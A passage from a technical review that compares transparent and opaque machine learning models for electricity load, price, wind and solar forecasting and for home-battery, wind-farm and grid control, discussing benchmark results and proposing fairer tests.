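In the ordinary GAM every multiplier θ is 1. The adaptive version updates the multipliers with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a drifting quantity from noisy measurements. When new load data arrive, the filter compares them with the forecast and moves the multipliers part of the way towards the values that would have corrected the error. It moves them further when the forecaster expects more drift relative to the noise.

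In an invented example with a single multiplier, the GAM forecasts 60,000 MW, but people are saving energy and the load is 54,000 MW. If the filter corrects 30% of the error each time, the multiplier drops from 1 to 0.97 and the next forecast is 58,200 MW. After three updates the forecast is 56,058 MW, and the error is about 2,060 MW. A filter that corrected 90% each time would cut the error to 600 MW in one update, but it would also treat every unusual day as a permanent change.

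The table shows the average errors that Doumèche and colleagues report, as a percentage of load. The second column shows the errors when the models also use an index of how many people are at work, which they calculated from mobile phone network data.

| Model | Standard inputs | With phone data |
|---|---|---|
| Load of the previous day | 5.5 | – |
| Fixed GAM | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Random forest | 3.5 | 2.7 |
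| Random forest, with resampling suited to time series | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Adaptive GAM | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Changing weighted average of several models | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Updating the GAM reduced its error far more than switching to a random forest did. The comparison favours the GAM because the forests were not continually updated in the same way. The weighted average of several models was slightly more accurate than the adaptive GAM, but the difference was within the margin of error. Among models that were not updated, the phone data widened the gap between the GAM and the forest, which suggests that the forest found interactions between the work index and other inputs that the GAM did not include.

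Das, Brégère and colleagues (2025), in *AutoML Algorithms for Online Generalized Additive Model Selection*, used an automatic search to choose a GAM's terms and the speed of its updates together. They trained on French data from 2017 to 2020, excluding the lockdowns, chose among the candidates using data from 2021 and 2022, and tested on 2023 and 2024. To reflect realistic data delays, the forecaster received data up to Friday on the following Monday morning, then forecast the next seven days.

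The handcrafted GAM that EDF researchers treat as the state of the art had an average error of 7.95% when fixed and 5.07% with updates, while the GAM from the joint search reached 2.20%. Searching for the best fixed formula first and adding the updates afterwards gave an error of 8.10%, slightly worse than the fixed handcrafted GAM. A formula can work well in a stable period and still be a poor basis for updating, for example if it has so many overlapping terms that the filter cannot identify which multiplier to change. Das and colleagues tested no opaque model, so their study does not measure the cost of transparency. But it shows that anyone who measures this cost with a fixed GAM on recent French data could be using one with more than three times the error of the best available GAM.

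An adaptive GAM remains traceable, because each forecast is still a sum that an operator can work out term by term. Tracing it takes more effort, because the operator has to multiply last year's temperature curve by this week's multiplier, and Das and colleagues fit a separate model for each hour of the day. The multipliers are also hard to interpret. If the temperature multiplier falls to 0.9 in a cold week, people may be heating less, or the filter may have wrongly assigned a general fall in demand to the temperature term.

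Updates can also make forecasts worse. Zimmermann and Ziel's GAM includes a slowly changing level of demand, which it holds constant when forecasting. The forecasts that started in spring 2020 therefore extended the low demand of the first lockdown through the following year. In France, the GAM without this term had a 6% lower error over the whole study. The researchers could plot the level term and see what had gone wrong. A version that included the lockdown dates reduced the error in both France and Germany, but it relied on dates that nobody knew in advance.

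Simple models may adapt faster when only a few weeks of new data are available. Hirose forecast the load of a Japanese research facility in April 2020, when staff had begun to work from home, using the recent number of COVID-19 infections as an extra input. The error was 4.0% for the transparent model, 3.9% for a plain linear model with few inputs, and 6.0% for LightGBM. This is weak evidence because it covers one building in one month, but a flexible model would be expected to do worse with very few relevant examples.

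Opaque models also benefit from updating. Hertel and colleagues found that a Transformer retrained every month beat one retrained once a year on both German datasets. None of these studies compared a well-tuned adaptive GAM with a regularly retrained Transformer or a pretrained network during a shock like that of 2022.

### A comparison that would settle the matter

The easiest useful step would be to add GAMs to the Karlsruhe benchmark. Hertel and colleagues have published their data, their code and every model's forecasts, so someone could fit a GAM and compare it without retraining the other models. If its error for TransnetBW were within a few percent of the Transformer's 143.6 MW, the linear model's 66% gap would mostly come from choosing a poor transparent model. If its error stayed near LightGBM's 186 MW, a TSO would have to weigh transparency against an error about 30% higher than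 the Transformer's.

The GAM would need the same care as the Transformer, with holiday terms, continual updates and a joint search like that of Das and colleagues. The researchers should also fix a limit on its size in advance, say 20 curves and five heatmaps, and report a larger version separately. Otherwise they could keep adding heatmaps until the model matched the Transformer but was too large to read.

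The test period should include sudden changes. The TransnetBW data start in 2015, so researchers could train on the early years and test every model on the lockdowns of 2020 and the winter of 2022–23. Each model would receive new data on the same schedule. Foundation models also need a live test, because their pretraining data may include those years. Hertel and colleagues plan to enter their best models in Energy Arena, a platform that compares energy forecasts under real operating conditions. Researchers could enter an adaptive GAM there under the same conditions.

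## Price, wind and solar forecasting

*EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) is a live benchmark of price, wind, solar and load forecasts that has been running since October 2026. It is built around Europe's day-ahead market, where traders bid for every quarter-hour of the next day. At 11:30 each morning, its server takes a snapshot of public data, runs every model on it and locks the forecasts before the market closes at noon. As on TS-Arena, no model can have seen the outcomes in advance.

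The benchmark covers Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany with Luxembourg, and the two Danish price zones. Its weather inputs come from three services, sampled at 153 points that reflect where the turbines, solar panels and people are. Price models also receive the TSOs' load forecast and the fuel cost of a gas-fired power station. Each score is a model's MAE divided by the MAE of a naive forecast that repeats the value from the same quarter-hour a week earlier.

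The linear model and LightGBM in the table trained on two years of data. The foundation model t0-gamma received only the last 28 days of data and a shorter summary of the same weather forecasts. The relative gap is between the linear model and the more accurate opaque model.

| | Price | Wind | Solar | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.273 | 0.184 | 0.474 | 1.514 |
| LightGBM | 0.262 | 0.143 | 0.381 | 0.685 |
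| t0-gamma | 0.224 | 0.162 | 0.344 | 0.586 |
| **Relative gap** | **22%** | **29%** | **38%** | **158%** |
| **Share given up** | **6%** | **5%** | **20%** | **224%** |

The small shares for price and wind understate the linear model's loss, because last week's wind is almost useless for predicting tomorrow's. Repeating the previous day's values gives a better naive forecast, with scores of 0.476 for price and 0.632 for wind. Relative to that forecast, the linear model loses about 19% of the improvement for price and 8% for wind.

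### Why the linear model failed on load

The linear model's load error was 51% higher than that of a naive forecast that repeats last week's load. Genov and colleagues do not explain this, but a possible cause is that the linear model received the weather and the calendar without any past load. It had to estimate the whole daily curve from those inputs, while the naive forecast copies last week's curve. Another linear model, which used only past values, scored 0.830 and beat the naive forecast.

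Missing past load cannot be the whole explanation, since LightGBM had the same inputs and scored 0.685. Its trees can learn that Sunday and Monday differ more at 8 AM than at 3 AM. A linear model adds one effect for Sunday and another for the hour, so it misses this pattern unless someone supplies the combination as an input. LightGBM also gave recent data more weight. The 158% gap therefore mostly reflects the linear model's unsuitable inputs, and a TSO would not deploy a linear model built this way.

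With only past values as inputs, the linear model did better than LightGBM on price (0.417 against 0.473), wind (0.495 against 0.562) and load (0.830 against 0.886), and did about equally well on solar.

### Weather inputs and model class

The table shows how much the linear model and t0-gamma gained from the weather and market inputs.

| | Price | Wind | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, past values only | 0.417 | 0.495 | 0.906 |
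| Linear model, with weather and market inputs | 0.273 | 0.184 | 0.474 |
| t0-gamma, past values only | 0.323 | 0.531 | 0.726 |
| t0-gamma, with weather and market inputs | 0.224 | 0.162 | 0.344 |

Adding weather inputs cut the linear model's wind error by 63% and t0-gamma's by 69%. When both models had these inputs, t0-gamma's wind error was only 12% lower than the linear model's. For solar, the inputs cut the linear model's error by 48% and t0-gamma's by 53%, and t0-gamma's error with them was 27% lower than the linear model's. The linear model with weather inputs had less than half the wind error of any model without them, including foundation models with hundreds of millions of parameters.

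On 8 October, Belgian wind farms produced between 3.1 and 3.9 GW until midday and about 1.1 GW by the evening. Without weather inputs, Chronos-2 forecast less than 0.3 GW throughout the day because it extrapolated from the recent calm. With weather inputs, its forecast followed the predicted weather but placed the evening drop too late.

Load forecasting is the exception because recent load already contains most of the pattern. In the foundation models that accept weather inputs directly, adding them changed load error by between −13% and +4%.

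### How far to trust the benchmark

The data cover 32 days of one autumn, so they miss summer's solar peaks and winter's demand peaks. Genov and colleagues call the rankings provisional. The models also ran on different sets of days. The linear model was scored on 424 forecasts, and LightGBM and t0-gamma on 390, where one forecast is one series on one day. A few unusually easy or hard days could shift a gap of 5%, but probably not one of 38%.

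Measuring error by MAE puts the linear model at a disadvantage. Genov and colleagues fitted it and LightGBM to minimise squared error, which leads a model to forecast the mean of the possible outcomes. MAE is lowest for forecasts of the median, which t0-gamma outputs. Across all four targets, the linear model's error is 41% higher than t0-gamma's by MAE and 30% higher by RMSE. LightGBM's is 7% higher by MAE and 1% higher by RMSE.

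The benchmark includes no GAM, EBM or decision tree, so its gaps are upper limits on the accuracy lost by using a transparent model. On Belgian and Dutch wind and solar, LightGBM was as accurate as the forecasts that grid operators publish before the market closes, while the best single foundation models had 16–22% more error. Two years of local data can evidently make up for a lack of pretraining. This suggests that a GAM, which can use the same data, could also do well on wind and solar.

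### A glass-box model for wind power

Liao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable modeling for wind power forecasting*, tested an EBM on seven wind datasets. The figures here are from the preprint, Liao, Porté-Agel and colleagues (2023). Five of the datasets come from a 2014 forecasting competition, where the task was to forecast a site's output 24 hours ahead from the east–west and north–south components of the wind at 10 and 100 metres above the ground. The table averages the RMSE over these five datasets, with output scaled from 0 to 1.

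| Model | RMSE | Gap to the LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.161 | – |
| EBM | 0.162 | 1% |
| XGBoost | 0.165 | 3% |
| GAM without pair terms | 0.173 | 8% |
| Single decision tree | 0.220 | 37% |
| Linear model | 0.283 | 76% |

The linear model does badly because its inputs split the wind into east–west and north–south components. A 10 m/s wind from the west and a 10 m/s wind from the east produce about the same power, but the east–west input is +10 in one case and −10 in the other. If a linear model raises its forecast for one, it has to lower it for the other. An engineer could avoid this by calculating the wind speed from the two components and using that as the input.

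A GAM can fit a U-shaped curve to each wind component, which solves most of the problem, but it still adds the two curves. Suppose a wind farm reaches its full output of 100 MW at 12 m/s, so a 12 m/s wind along either axis gives 100 MW. If both components are 12 m/s, the wind speed is 17 m/s and the output is still 100 MW, but the GAM forecasts 200 MW. An EBM can correct this by learning a pair term of −100 MW for that combination.

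With four inputs, the EBM has only four curves and six heatmaps, few enough for an engineer to study. But the curves for wind at 10 metres and at 100 metres are hard to interpret separately, because the winds at the two heights are almost perfectly correlated and the EBM divides the effect between them.

For the other two datasets, Liao and colleagues forecast 30 minutes to four hours ahead from the previous 12 hours of output. At a Swiss wind farm, the LSTM, the EBM and the linear model all had an RMSE of 0.111 at 30 minutes. At four hours, the LSTM's RMSE was 0.183, compared with 0.186 for the EBM (2% higher) and 0.201 for the linear model (10% higher).

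This is good evidence that an EBM can match a modest neural network at a single site. The networks had at most 64 neurons in a layer, and the comparison included no foundation model. Forecasting wind for a whole country also uses dozens of weather points instead of four inputs, which produces many more heatmaps.

### Linear and neural forecasts of the day-ahead price

Researchers often compare day-ahead price forecasts against LEAR, a linear model. It fits a separate equation for each hour, using recent prices, fuel prices and forecasts of load, wind and solar, and a penalty on the weights sets many of them to zero. LEAR is a respectable benchmark, but better linear models exist, and this accounts for much of the disagreement between recent studies.

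El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested price models for Germany and Spain over two years from January 2023. These included their own linear models and neural networks, and averages of ten of each, weighted by recent accuracy. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, compared LEAR with neural networks in three countries from 2021 to 2025. Their most accurate models were versions of TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. The table gives the MAE in euros per megawatt-hour.

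| Study | Market | Best linear | Best neural | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Mahtout and Ziel | Germany | 12.58 | 11.55 | 9% |
| El Mahtout and Ziel | Spain | 11.25 | 10.79 | 4% |
| Lipiecki and Weron | Germany | 15.93 | 12.59 | 27% |
| Lipiecki and Weron | Poland | 14.86 | 13.25 | 12% |
| Lipiecki and Weron | Spain | 13.33 | 11.01 | 21% |

El Mahtout and Ziel also ran LEAR, and in Germany its MAE was 16.16, 40% above their best neural result. Their own linear models, which they trained to minimise absolute error and updated daily starting from the previous day's weights, closed most of that gap. The gaps Lipiecki and Weron report would probably shrink too if they added linear models of this kind.

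The better linear models are also easy to read. One uses only about 15 inputs for each hour, and its MAE in Germany was 13.86, against 13.68 for a version with 175 inputs. A weighted average of ten such models is also linear, so it can still be read in the same way. If one model lowers its price forecast by €0.80 for each extra gigawatt of wind and another by €1.20, with weights of 75% and 25%, the combined forecast falls by €0.90. The weights change daily, so an operator has to look up the current ones.

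A GAM with the same 15 or so inputs had an MAE of 15.34, worse than the linear model's. Linear models ranked near the bottom in Billa and colleagues' benchmark of transparent methods, but those tests did not involve prices that drift from month to month. A researcher who tries only one transparent model, even a flexible one, may overestimate how much accuracy transparent models lose.

The energy crisis made forecasting much harder for every model. El Mahtout and Ziel's best neural average had an MAE of 5.94 in Germany in early 2021 and 24.31 from September 2021 to January 2023. Their GAM's error was higher than the neural average's by 21% before the crisis, 36% during it and 42% in the following year. But in that last year the GAM and LEAR both beat a standard deep neural network. El Mahtout and Ziel did not report results for their purely linear models in these periods.

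El Mahtout and Ziel's most accurate single models for Germany combine a linear part with a small neural network, while in Spain a neural network without the linear part did slightly better. The linear part of the combined models looks readable, but its weights are not reliable, because the neural part can also learn linear effects and training does not determine which part learns them. A known mathematical correction can separate the two, but El Mahtout and Ziel left it out because they were interested in accuracy. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) reports a similar gain from combining the two parts, with an RMSE of 28.4 against 30.4 for the better of its two linear models.

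Some published accuracy gaps are too weak to use as evidence. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning Algorithms for Electricity Price Forecasting*, report an RMSE of 10.74 for linear regression on Spanish prices and 5.24 for a nearest-neighbour method, which averages the prices of the five most similar hours. The inputs they describe do not include past prices, which the linear model needs most. If they split the data at random, the most similar hours could also be the ones just before and after the hour being forecast. Billa and colleagues count nearest-neighbour prediction as transparent, so the study hardly shows that transparency reduces accuracy.

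Kleinebrahm, Berrisch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Energy-Arena* that the official European wind and solar forecasts for the next day appear after 6 PM, but the day-ahead market closes at noon. The studies by El Mahtout and Ziel and by Lipiecki and Weron both used these forecasts as inputs, so their reported errors are probably too low. The gaps between linear and neural models may still be about right, because both kinds of model had the same advantage.

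### What the price error costs a battery

Lipiecki and Weron also calculated how much a 1 MWh battery would earn by using the forecasts to buy electricity in one hour and sell it in a later one. If the battery accepted any price, it would have earned €128,843 in Germany over five years with LEAR and €132,716 with the best foundation model. Earnings with LEAR were 2.9% lower, although its forecast error was 27% higher than the lowest. They were 3.5% lower in Poland and 3.0% lower in Spain.

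The loss is small because the battery's trades depend only on which hours are cheap and which are expensive. If the real prices are €30 at 3 PM and €110 at 9 PM, a forecast of €50 and €130 is €20 too high both times but still leads to the same trade. The whole error would carry into a company's forecast of its electricity bill.

A cautious trader sets limit prices, which requires a range for each price as well as a single forecast. In the most cautious setting, LEAR earned 14% less than the best model in Germany, 23% less in Poland and 18% less in Spain. Part of this gap probably arises because Lipiecki and Weron derived LEAR's ranges from its errors over the past year. Mitra, a pretrained neural network whose ranges they derived the same way, earned even less than LEAR in all three countries. The most profitable model in this setting was a neural network that outputs the range directly.

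### Balancing prices in Norway

The accuracy lost by using a transparent model is harder to judge for the prices of raising and lowering output in Norway's balancing market. Våle and colleagues forecast these prices for five zones, using data from January 2021 to March 2025. Their inputs included the day-ahead (spot) price, forecasts of consumption, hydropower and wind, and the hour and month. They conclude that the EBM's accuracy is comparable to XGBoost's. The table shows their test results for the price of raising output.

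| Zone | XGBoost, MAE | EBM, MAE | Stacked, MAE | XGBoost, RMSE | EBM, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO1 | 8.94 | 6.81 | 6.78 | 26.17 | 24.54 |
| NO2 | 4.88 | 7.21 | 4.77 | 24.19 | 24.71 |
| NO3 | 4.96 | 10.34 | 4.88 | 26.33 | 29.08 |
| NO4 | 4.64 | 6.85 | 4.71 | 25.06 | 26.05 |
| NO5 | 6.66 | 7.79 | 5.72 | 25.75 | 25.06 |

"Comparable" is a fair description by RMSE, where the EBM ranges from 6% better to 10% worse, but not by MAE. The EBM's MAE is lower in NO1, but 17% higher in NO5, 48% higher in NO2 and NO4, and more than twice as high in NO3. For the price of lowering output, its MAE is higher in all five zones, by 3% to 37%.

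The two measures disagree because the balancing price usually equals the spot price. In NO3, the two prices were equal in 78% of the quarter-hours in the test. Våle and colleagues also report the errors for the remaining 22% alone, so readers can calculate the errors for the 78%.

| NO3, price of raising output | XGBoost, MAE | EBM, MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing price equals spot price (78%) | 2.6 | 9.4 |
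| Balancing price departs from spot price (22%) | 13.5 | 13.8 |

The EBM does much worse than XGBoost in ordinary periods, when the right answer is the spot price. Both models miss departures from the spot price by about the same amount. Some of those misses are very large, and squaring increases their weight, so the 22% of periods with departures account for 94% of XGBoost's total squared error. The RMSE therefore mostly measures error in periods where the two models are about equally inaccurate.

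The EBM's additive form may be one cause of its errors in ordinary periods. The formula in the paper has no pair terms. Heating demand and hydropower may matter only when the TSO needs extra power, but an EBM without pair terms always adds their effects to the spot price.

The departures matter most to a trader because that is when an imbalance becomes expensive. Neither model forecasts them well. In NO3 and NO4, repeating the last observed price beat both models in these periods, and for the price of lowering output it beat XGBoost in all five zones. Choosing the EBM loses little accuracy here, but only because XGBoost also forecasts these periods poorly.

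Våle and colleagues also tested a stacked model, which adds an XGBoost correction to the EBM. Its MAE for raising output was lower than XGBoost's in every zone except NO4. In NO1 the correction lowered the EBM's MAE by only 0.03, so a trader there could use the EBM alone. In NO3 it cut the MAE from 10.34 to 4.88, so the opaque correction must average at least 5.46 in absolute size. That is larger than the stacked model's error, so a trader who read only the EBM part would learn little about how the final forecast was made.

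The study does not compare against the simple rule of forecasting that the balancing price will equal the spot price. This rule is completely transparent and would have been exactly right in 69% to 79% of the test periods for raising output. A small decision tree could then estimate when the two prices are likely to differ, and a GAM could estimate by how much.

### A test that would settle the question

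EnergyBench could directly measure how much accuracy transparent models lose if somebody entered an EBM and an adaptive GAM. The benchmark accepts models as code and runs them on its own data snapshot, so any gap would come from the models rather than from better weather data. Energy-Arena is open to anyone and scores forecasts over periods of up to a year, but its participants choose their own inputs, and Kleinebrahm and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify restrictions on those inputs.

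The new models should train on the same two years as LightGBM and receive past values along with the weather. The linear model should also receive past load, because its current load score is not very informative. For prices, the comparison should include a daily-updated linear average like El Mahtout and Ziel's, which may be harder to beat than a GAM.

The test would have to run for at least a year. Over 18 days, the most accurate foundation model's error was 11% higher than that of the grid operators' forecasts, give or take about 12 percentage points. If the days were independent, a year would reduce that margin to about 3 points, enough to detect a 5% loss of accuracy from using a transparent model but not a 1% loss like the one Liao and colleagues found for wind. Genov and colleagues chose their comparisons after seeing the record, so researchers running the test should also publish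 theirs in advance, including the days, the error measure and the largest model that still counts as readable.

Balancing prices need a separate test, because EnergyBench does not include them. The test should use the spot price as its reference and score ordinary periods separately from departures from it. It should also convert forecast errors into imbalance costs, since a model that is 5% less accurate on average could still cost less to use if it gave earlier warning of a few expensive hours.

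## Demand response and grid control: what readable rules lose

Forecast errors cost money only when they affect people's decisions. A controller makes the decisions itself, so researchers can measure what a readable controller loses in euros, discomfort or days before a simulated blackout. The comparison should include the device's existing simple rule, because a decision tree that nearly matches a neural network is of little use if that rule does as well as both.

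### Heat pumps and batteries in simulated homes

Van Puyvelde and colleagues tested their heat-pump trees in BOPTEST, a building simulator. The neural network and the trees copied from it learned from two months of data and were tested over another 14 days. The score combined the electricity bill with how long and by how much the room was too cold or too warm. With enough decision nodes, trees that grow deeper only where needed scored closer to the network than full trees of the same size did. But the paper shows the results only in a box plot, without numerical values, and the test included no ordinary thermostat rule. The results are good evidence for this way of building trees, but they aren't detailed enough to work out what the occupant would lose with a tree instead of the network.

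*How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* used the same simulator to train decision trees without a teacher model. In the first week of the coldest test period, its best tree kept the room temperature just above the lower comfort limit whenever the house was occupied. This was the cheapest way to stay comfortable because the electricity price was constant.

Better figures are available for home batteries. In *Distill2Explain*, Gokhale and colleagues simulated a Belgian household with rooftop panels, using real solar output, demand and day-ahead prices. Each hour the controller could charge or discharge the battery at full or half power, or leave it idle. The baseline was the rule built into most home batteries, which stores surplus solar power and uses it as soon as the household needs it. With decision trees of two or three levels, the household's electricity costs were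 about 5% higher than with the neural network the trees copied, and 20–25% lower than with the built-in rule.

These trees are small enough for a householder to follow. A two-level tree stores 10 numbers, compared with about 4,800 in the network. One tree charged the battery only when solar output was high and demand was low. In a simplified version of the task, the network discharged a nearly full battery when both the price and demand were low, which the researchers found hard to justify, while the trees' choices were easier to explain.

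Training was unreliable, though. With an artificial price that switched between two levels, three of the five training runs produced good trees and the other two produced noticeably worse ones. A company could train several trees and keep the one that does best in simulation, so this problem mostly adds computing time.

Gokhale, Claessens and Develder (2024), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning-based Home Energy Management Systems using Differentiable Decision Trees*, trained a decision tree directly as the controller for a simulated household with a 10 kWh battery, rather than having it copy a neural network. The table gives the average over five training runs.

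| Controller | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| Built-in rule | €4.70 |
| Two-level tree | €3.47 |
| Neural network | €3.34 |
| Three-level tree | €3.02 |

The two-level tree achieves about 90% of the network's saving over the built-in rule, and the three-level tree is 10% cheaper than the network. A neural network can imitate a three-level tree very closely, so a network at least as good must exist, but the training did not find it. The result is evidence that small trees can be easier to train on this task, but not that they are better than the best network.

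Part of the trees' advantage over the built-in rule may also come from the weakness of that rule, which ignores prices altogether. Graf and Emami compared learned controllers with a rule that somebody had tuned. They simulated the cooling of a house where electricity cost ten times as much between noon and 6 PM. Their rule has three lines:

- If electricity is expensive now, set the thermostat to 30 °C, which in effect turns the cooling off.
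- If it will soon be expensive, set it to 15 °C to cool the house in advance.
- Otherwise, set it to 20 °C.

They tuned the rule on June weather, trained a soft decision tree and a neural network on the same month, and then ran all three unchanged in nine other months. The rule was cheapest overall, although it used only two inputs and the network used 26. The network did no better than the tree. The rule did badly in cool months, probably because it cooled a house that did not need cooling, which an engineer could fix by adding a fourth line to the rule.

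Graf and Emami expect hand-written rules to become unmanageable as the task gets more complicated. That is plausible for a home with a heat pump, a battery and an electric car, where the best use of each depends on the other two. But a tuned rule is also a transparent model, and most studies of home energy leave it out.

### An office battery replayed from measurements

Butt and colleagues used measurements from a real building, mostly offices, on the campus of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. They tested the controllers only by replaying this data, so no controller operated the battery. Their five-level tree kept only €29 of the neural network's €568 gain over the existing controller. This 95% loss is far larger than in any other study here.

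There are good reasons to doubt the size of that loss. The replay limits the battery to 60 amperes at about 50 volts, or 3 kW. Discharging at full power for half of the 19-day test would deliver about 680 kWh. Earning €568 from that would take a margin of more than €0.80 per kWh, several times the usual wholesale price. The totals also include penalties for commands that the battery could not have carried out, so it is safer to treat them as scores than as money.

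The scores also vary widely between networks. Butt and colleagues trained six kinds, and the four in their main comparison scored 568, 223, −21 and −132. The tree scored 29, better than two of them. Removing an input sometimes helped. For example, the network that had scored 223 reached 436 without current demand. If retraining can change a score by hundreds, the best of several scores on one short test is probably partly luck, and comparing the tree with it overstates the tree's loss. A realistic estimate of that loss would need several training runs and a longer test.

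### A test on physical batteries

The only test on physical equipment took place in Brussels, where Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, used four installations that reproduce the wiring of a house. The batteries, solar panels and grid meters were real. Nobody lived there, and electric heaters imitated the consumption of a household and the charging of a car. Every day at 3 PM the four controllers moved to different houses, so that over 48 days each spent 12 days in each house. The controllers were:

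- **The built-in rule**, which stores surplus solar power and charges the car immediately at full power.
- **A pair of decision trees for each house**, one for the battery and one for the car. A search program tried a million candidates in a simulation of January to March 2024 and kept the best.
- **Model predictive control**, which forecasts the hours ahead, calculates the cheapest plan, and recalculates every 15 minutes.
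- **A neural network** that had first learned to imitate the built-in rule and continued learning during the test.

Model predictive control is hard to classify as transparent or opaque. Its equations are readable, but its forecasts here came from an opaque LightGBM model, and nobody can follow by hand how the optimiser arrives at a plan.

The costs of the rule, the trees and model predictive control were within 0.6% of each other, while the neural network cost 25.5% more. This is weak evidence against neural networks, because the network had only 12 days to learn in each house. In an earlier simulation, a similar network took about two years to match model predictive control. If that also held in real homes, the extra bills during training would come to about €334 per house.

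In the third house, the tree charged the battery from midnight until 3 PM, which suited the dark months of its training data. In spring, it bought power that the panels would have supplied for free. When Ruddick and colleagues replaced this strategy with the built-in rule in simulation, the trees' bill fell by €10.50, enough to make them cheaper than the rule overall. An engineer reading the tree in April could have spotted the winter strategy, but nobody corrected the tree before the test, so its transparency saved no money.

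The errors in model predictive control, which relies on forecasts that the trees did not use, were harder to find. After a meter failure, one set of solar readings arrived in the wrong order, and the program forecast 300–400 watts of solar power in the middle of the night. It then charged the car at high power, which raised the household's peak consumption, and the tariff charges for that peak. The researchers found the error by reproducing the controller in a simulation and comparing the simulated and real controllers day by day.

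The trees also exceeded the limit on each house's grid connection the least, because they charged the car more slowly. They exceeded it by a total of 27 watt-hours over the test, compared with 408 for the rule and 594 for the neural network. A safety program corrected dangerous commands from all the controllers, so these totals include only the violations it failed to prevent.

In simulation, model predictive control would have cost about €138 with perfect knowledge of the future, but its actual bill was €172.80. Better controllers could therefore save a lot in principle, although no real controller has perfect forecasts. The thesis that followed, *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems*, simulated a representative set of electrified Belgian homes. It found the clearest savings in poorly insulated homes and in those with a car charger or solar panels. On average, the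 savings did not yet cover the cost and effort of installing the controllers. For many households, then, whether to replace the built-in rule at all matters more than whether to replace it with a tree or a neural network.

### A wind farm's imbalance costs

In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, the controller decides how far a wind farm should depart from its schedule in response to the expected imbalance price. The controllers were trained on data from Norther, a 370 MW farm off the Belgian coast, covering January 2022 to June 2023, and tested on the following six months. No controller ran on the farm itself. Because a farm this large can change the price by its own actions, the simulator recalculated each price with the Belgian transmission system operator's formula.

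The table gives the average imbalance cost in euros per MW of capacity per 15-minute settlement period. The last column shows how much of the neural policy's saving each controller loses.

| Controller | Cost | Share given up |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 3.22 | 100% |
| Price threshold | 1.47 | 42% |
| Two-level tree | 1.21 | 33% |
| Three-level tree | 0.75 | 18% |
| Full EBM | 0.36 | 5% |
| EBM pruned by experts | 0.63 | 14% |
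| EBM pruned by experts, with value weights | 0.58 | 12% |
| Neural policy | 0.21 | 0% |

Many companies use a simple price threshold rule. If the latest price estimate is below −€186 per MWh, the wind farm cuts its output to the minimum, and if it is above €230, the farm produces as much as the wind allows.

Replacing the neural policy with the full EBM raised the cost by €0.15. Pruning the EBM to terms that an expert could justify raised it by another €0.27. Over the six-month test, these increases would come to roughly €1.0 million and €1.8 million for the whole farm. Weighting the training by the money at stake recovered about €0.3 million.

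A person can plot all five curves and ten heatmaps of the full EBM, so it is already transparent, and only the €0.15 is a cost of transparency. The additional €0.27 comes from a stricter requirement, that a market expert be able to defend every term to the TSO and the farm's operator.

One of the rejected terms shows why somebody might impose this requirement. It depends on how far the farm has departed from its schedule during the current settlement period. In the full EBM, a surplus raised the farm's target output further, and a shortfall lowered it. That is reasonable if the controller has deliberately been cutting output, because it continues the same strategy. But a surplus can also arise because the wind was stronger than forecast, and then the term pushes the farm further from its schedule, regardless of what the grid needs. The researchers replaced the term with a heatmap that combines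 the deviation with the estimated forecast error, so that the controller responds only when it is already cutting output. The final model has one curve, for the price, and six heatmaps.

The full EBM's advantage held up on six months of new data, so the terms removed by pruning were not simply fitting noise in the training period. They may still have depended on how other traders behaved in 2022 and 2023, and a single test period is not enough to tell. If those traders change their strategies, the gap might narrow, or the pruned model might even do better.

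The researchers also learned about the market by plotting the curves. They expected the controller to cut output more as prices became more negative, but it cut most sharply between −€150 and −€200 per MWh. They found that the final price was more likely to end up negative when prices were in this range, possibly because other companies react only at lower prices and so have not yet pushed the price back up. The neural policy had the same dip, but it would have been hard to notice there.

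Part of the readable controller's input is opaque. Chronos-2 forecasts the grid's surplus or shortage, and a separate machine learning model forecasts the farm's output. A trader can explain how the controller responds to a forecast surplus of 200 MW, but not why Chronos-2 predicted that surplus.

None of the controllers offered much protection in the worst periods. The costliest period came to €212 per MW without control and €193 to €198 with a controller. The neural policy did better on rare opportunities for profit. It earned €114 per MW in its most profitable period, while the pruned EBMs never earned more than €73, the same maximum as without control.

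### Switching a simulated grid

Grid operators can also use controllers to keep lines within their limits. *TreeC* (Ruddick, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues, 2023), an early test of trees in this role, scored controllers on a simulated grid by the energy they lost and the limits they violated, with lower scores being better. The tree averaged 19.2, which was 19% worse than a neural controller at 16.2, and model predictive control averaged 14.4. The later thesis tested trees on a small benchmark grid with a solar plant, a wind farm and a battery. The better of two neural controllers did only slightly better than the trees, apart from a few runs in which it did badly.

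Dmitruka and Freivalds studied a different kind of control, in which the operator changes how the grid is connected. Many substations have two busbars, the metal bars to which lines, generators and loads connect. Moving a line from one busbar to the other reroutes power, which can relieve an overloaded line without cutting anyone off. Their simulated grid has 14 substations and 20 lines, and the controller can choose among 219 actions every five minutes. Each episode lasts three weeks unless the grid collapses first.

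The table shows how many of 100 test episodes lasted one, two and three weeks. The neural network is the teacher, and the decision tree and random forest are copies of it.

| | No action | Neural network | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 26 | 72 | 85 | 85 |
| Two weeks | 8 | 53 | 72 | 72 |
| Three weeks | 3 | 37 | 59 | 59 |

The tree completed 22 more episodes than its teacher network. Random variation between sets of 100 episodes would typically produce a difference of about seven, so the tree is very probably better than this network. This does not show that transparency improves performance, because that would require beating the best opaque model, and this network was far from the best.

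Dmitruka and Freivalds trained the network for only 200,000 steps, and at the end it still split its probability among several actions in many situations. It sampled its actions from these probabilities, so it occasionally picked a bad one. The tree always picks the same action in the same state. Suppose, for example, that the network picks the right action 95% of the time and an episode contains ten critical decisions. The network gets all ten right in only about 60% of episodes, while a tree that stores the network's most common choice in each state gets all ten right every time.

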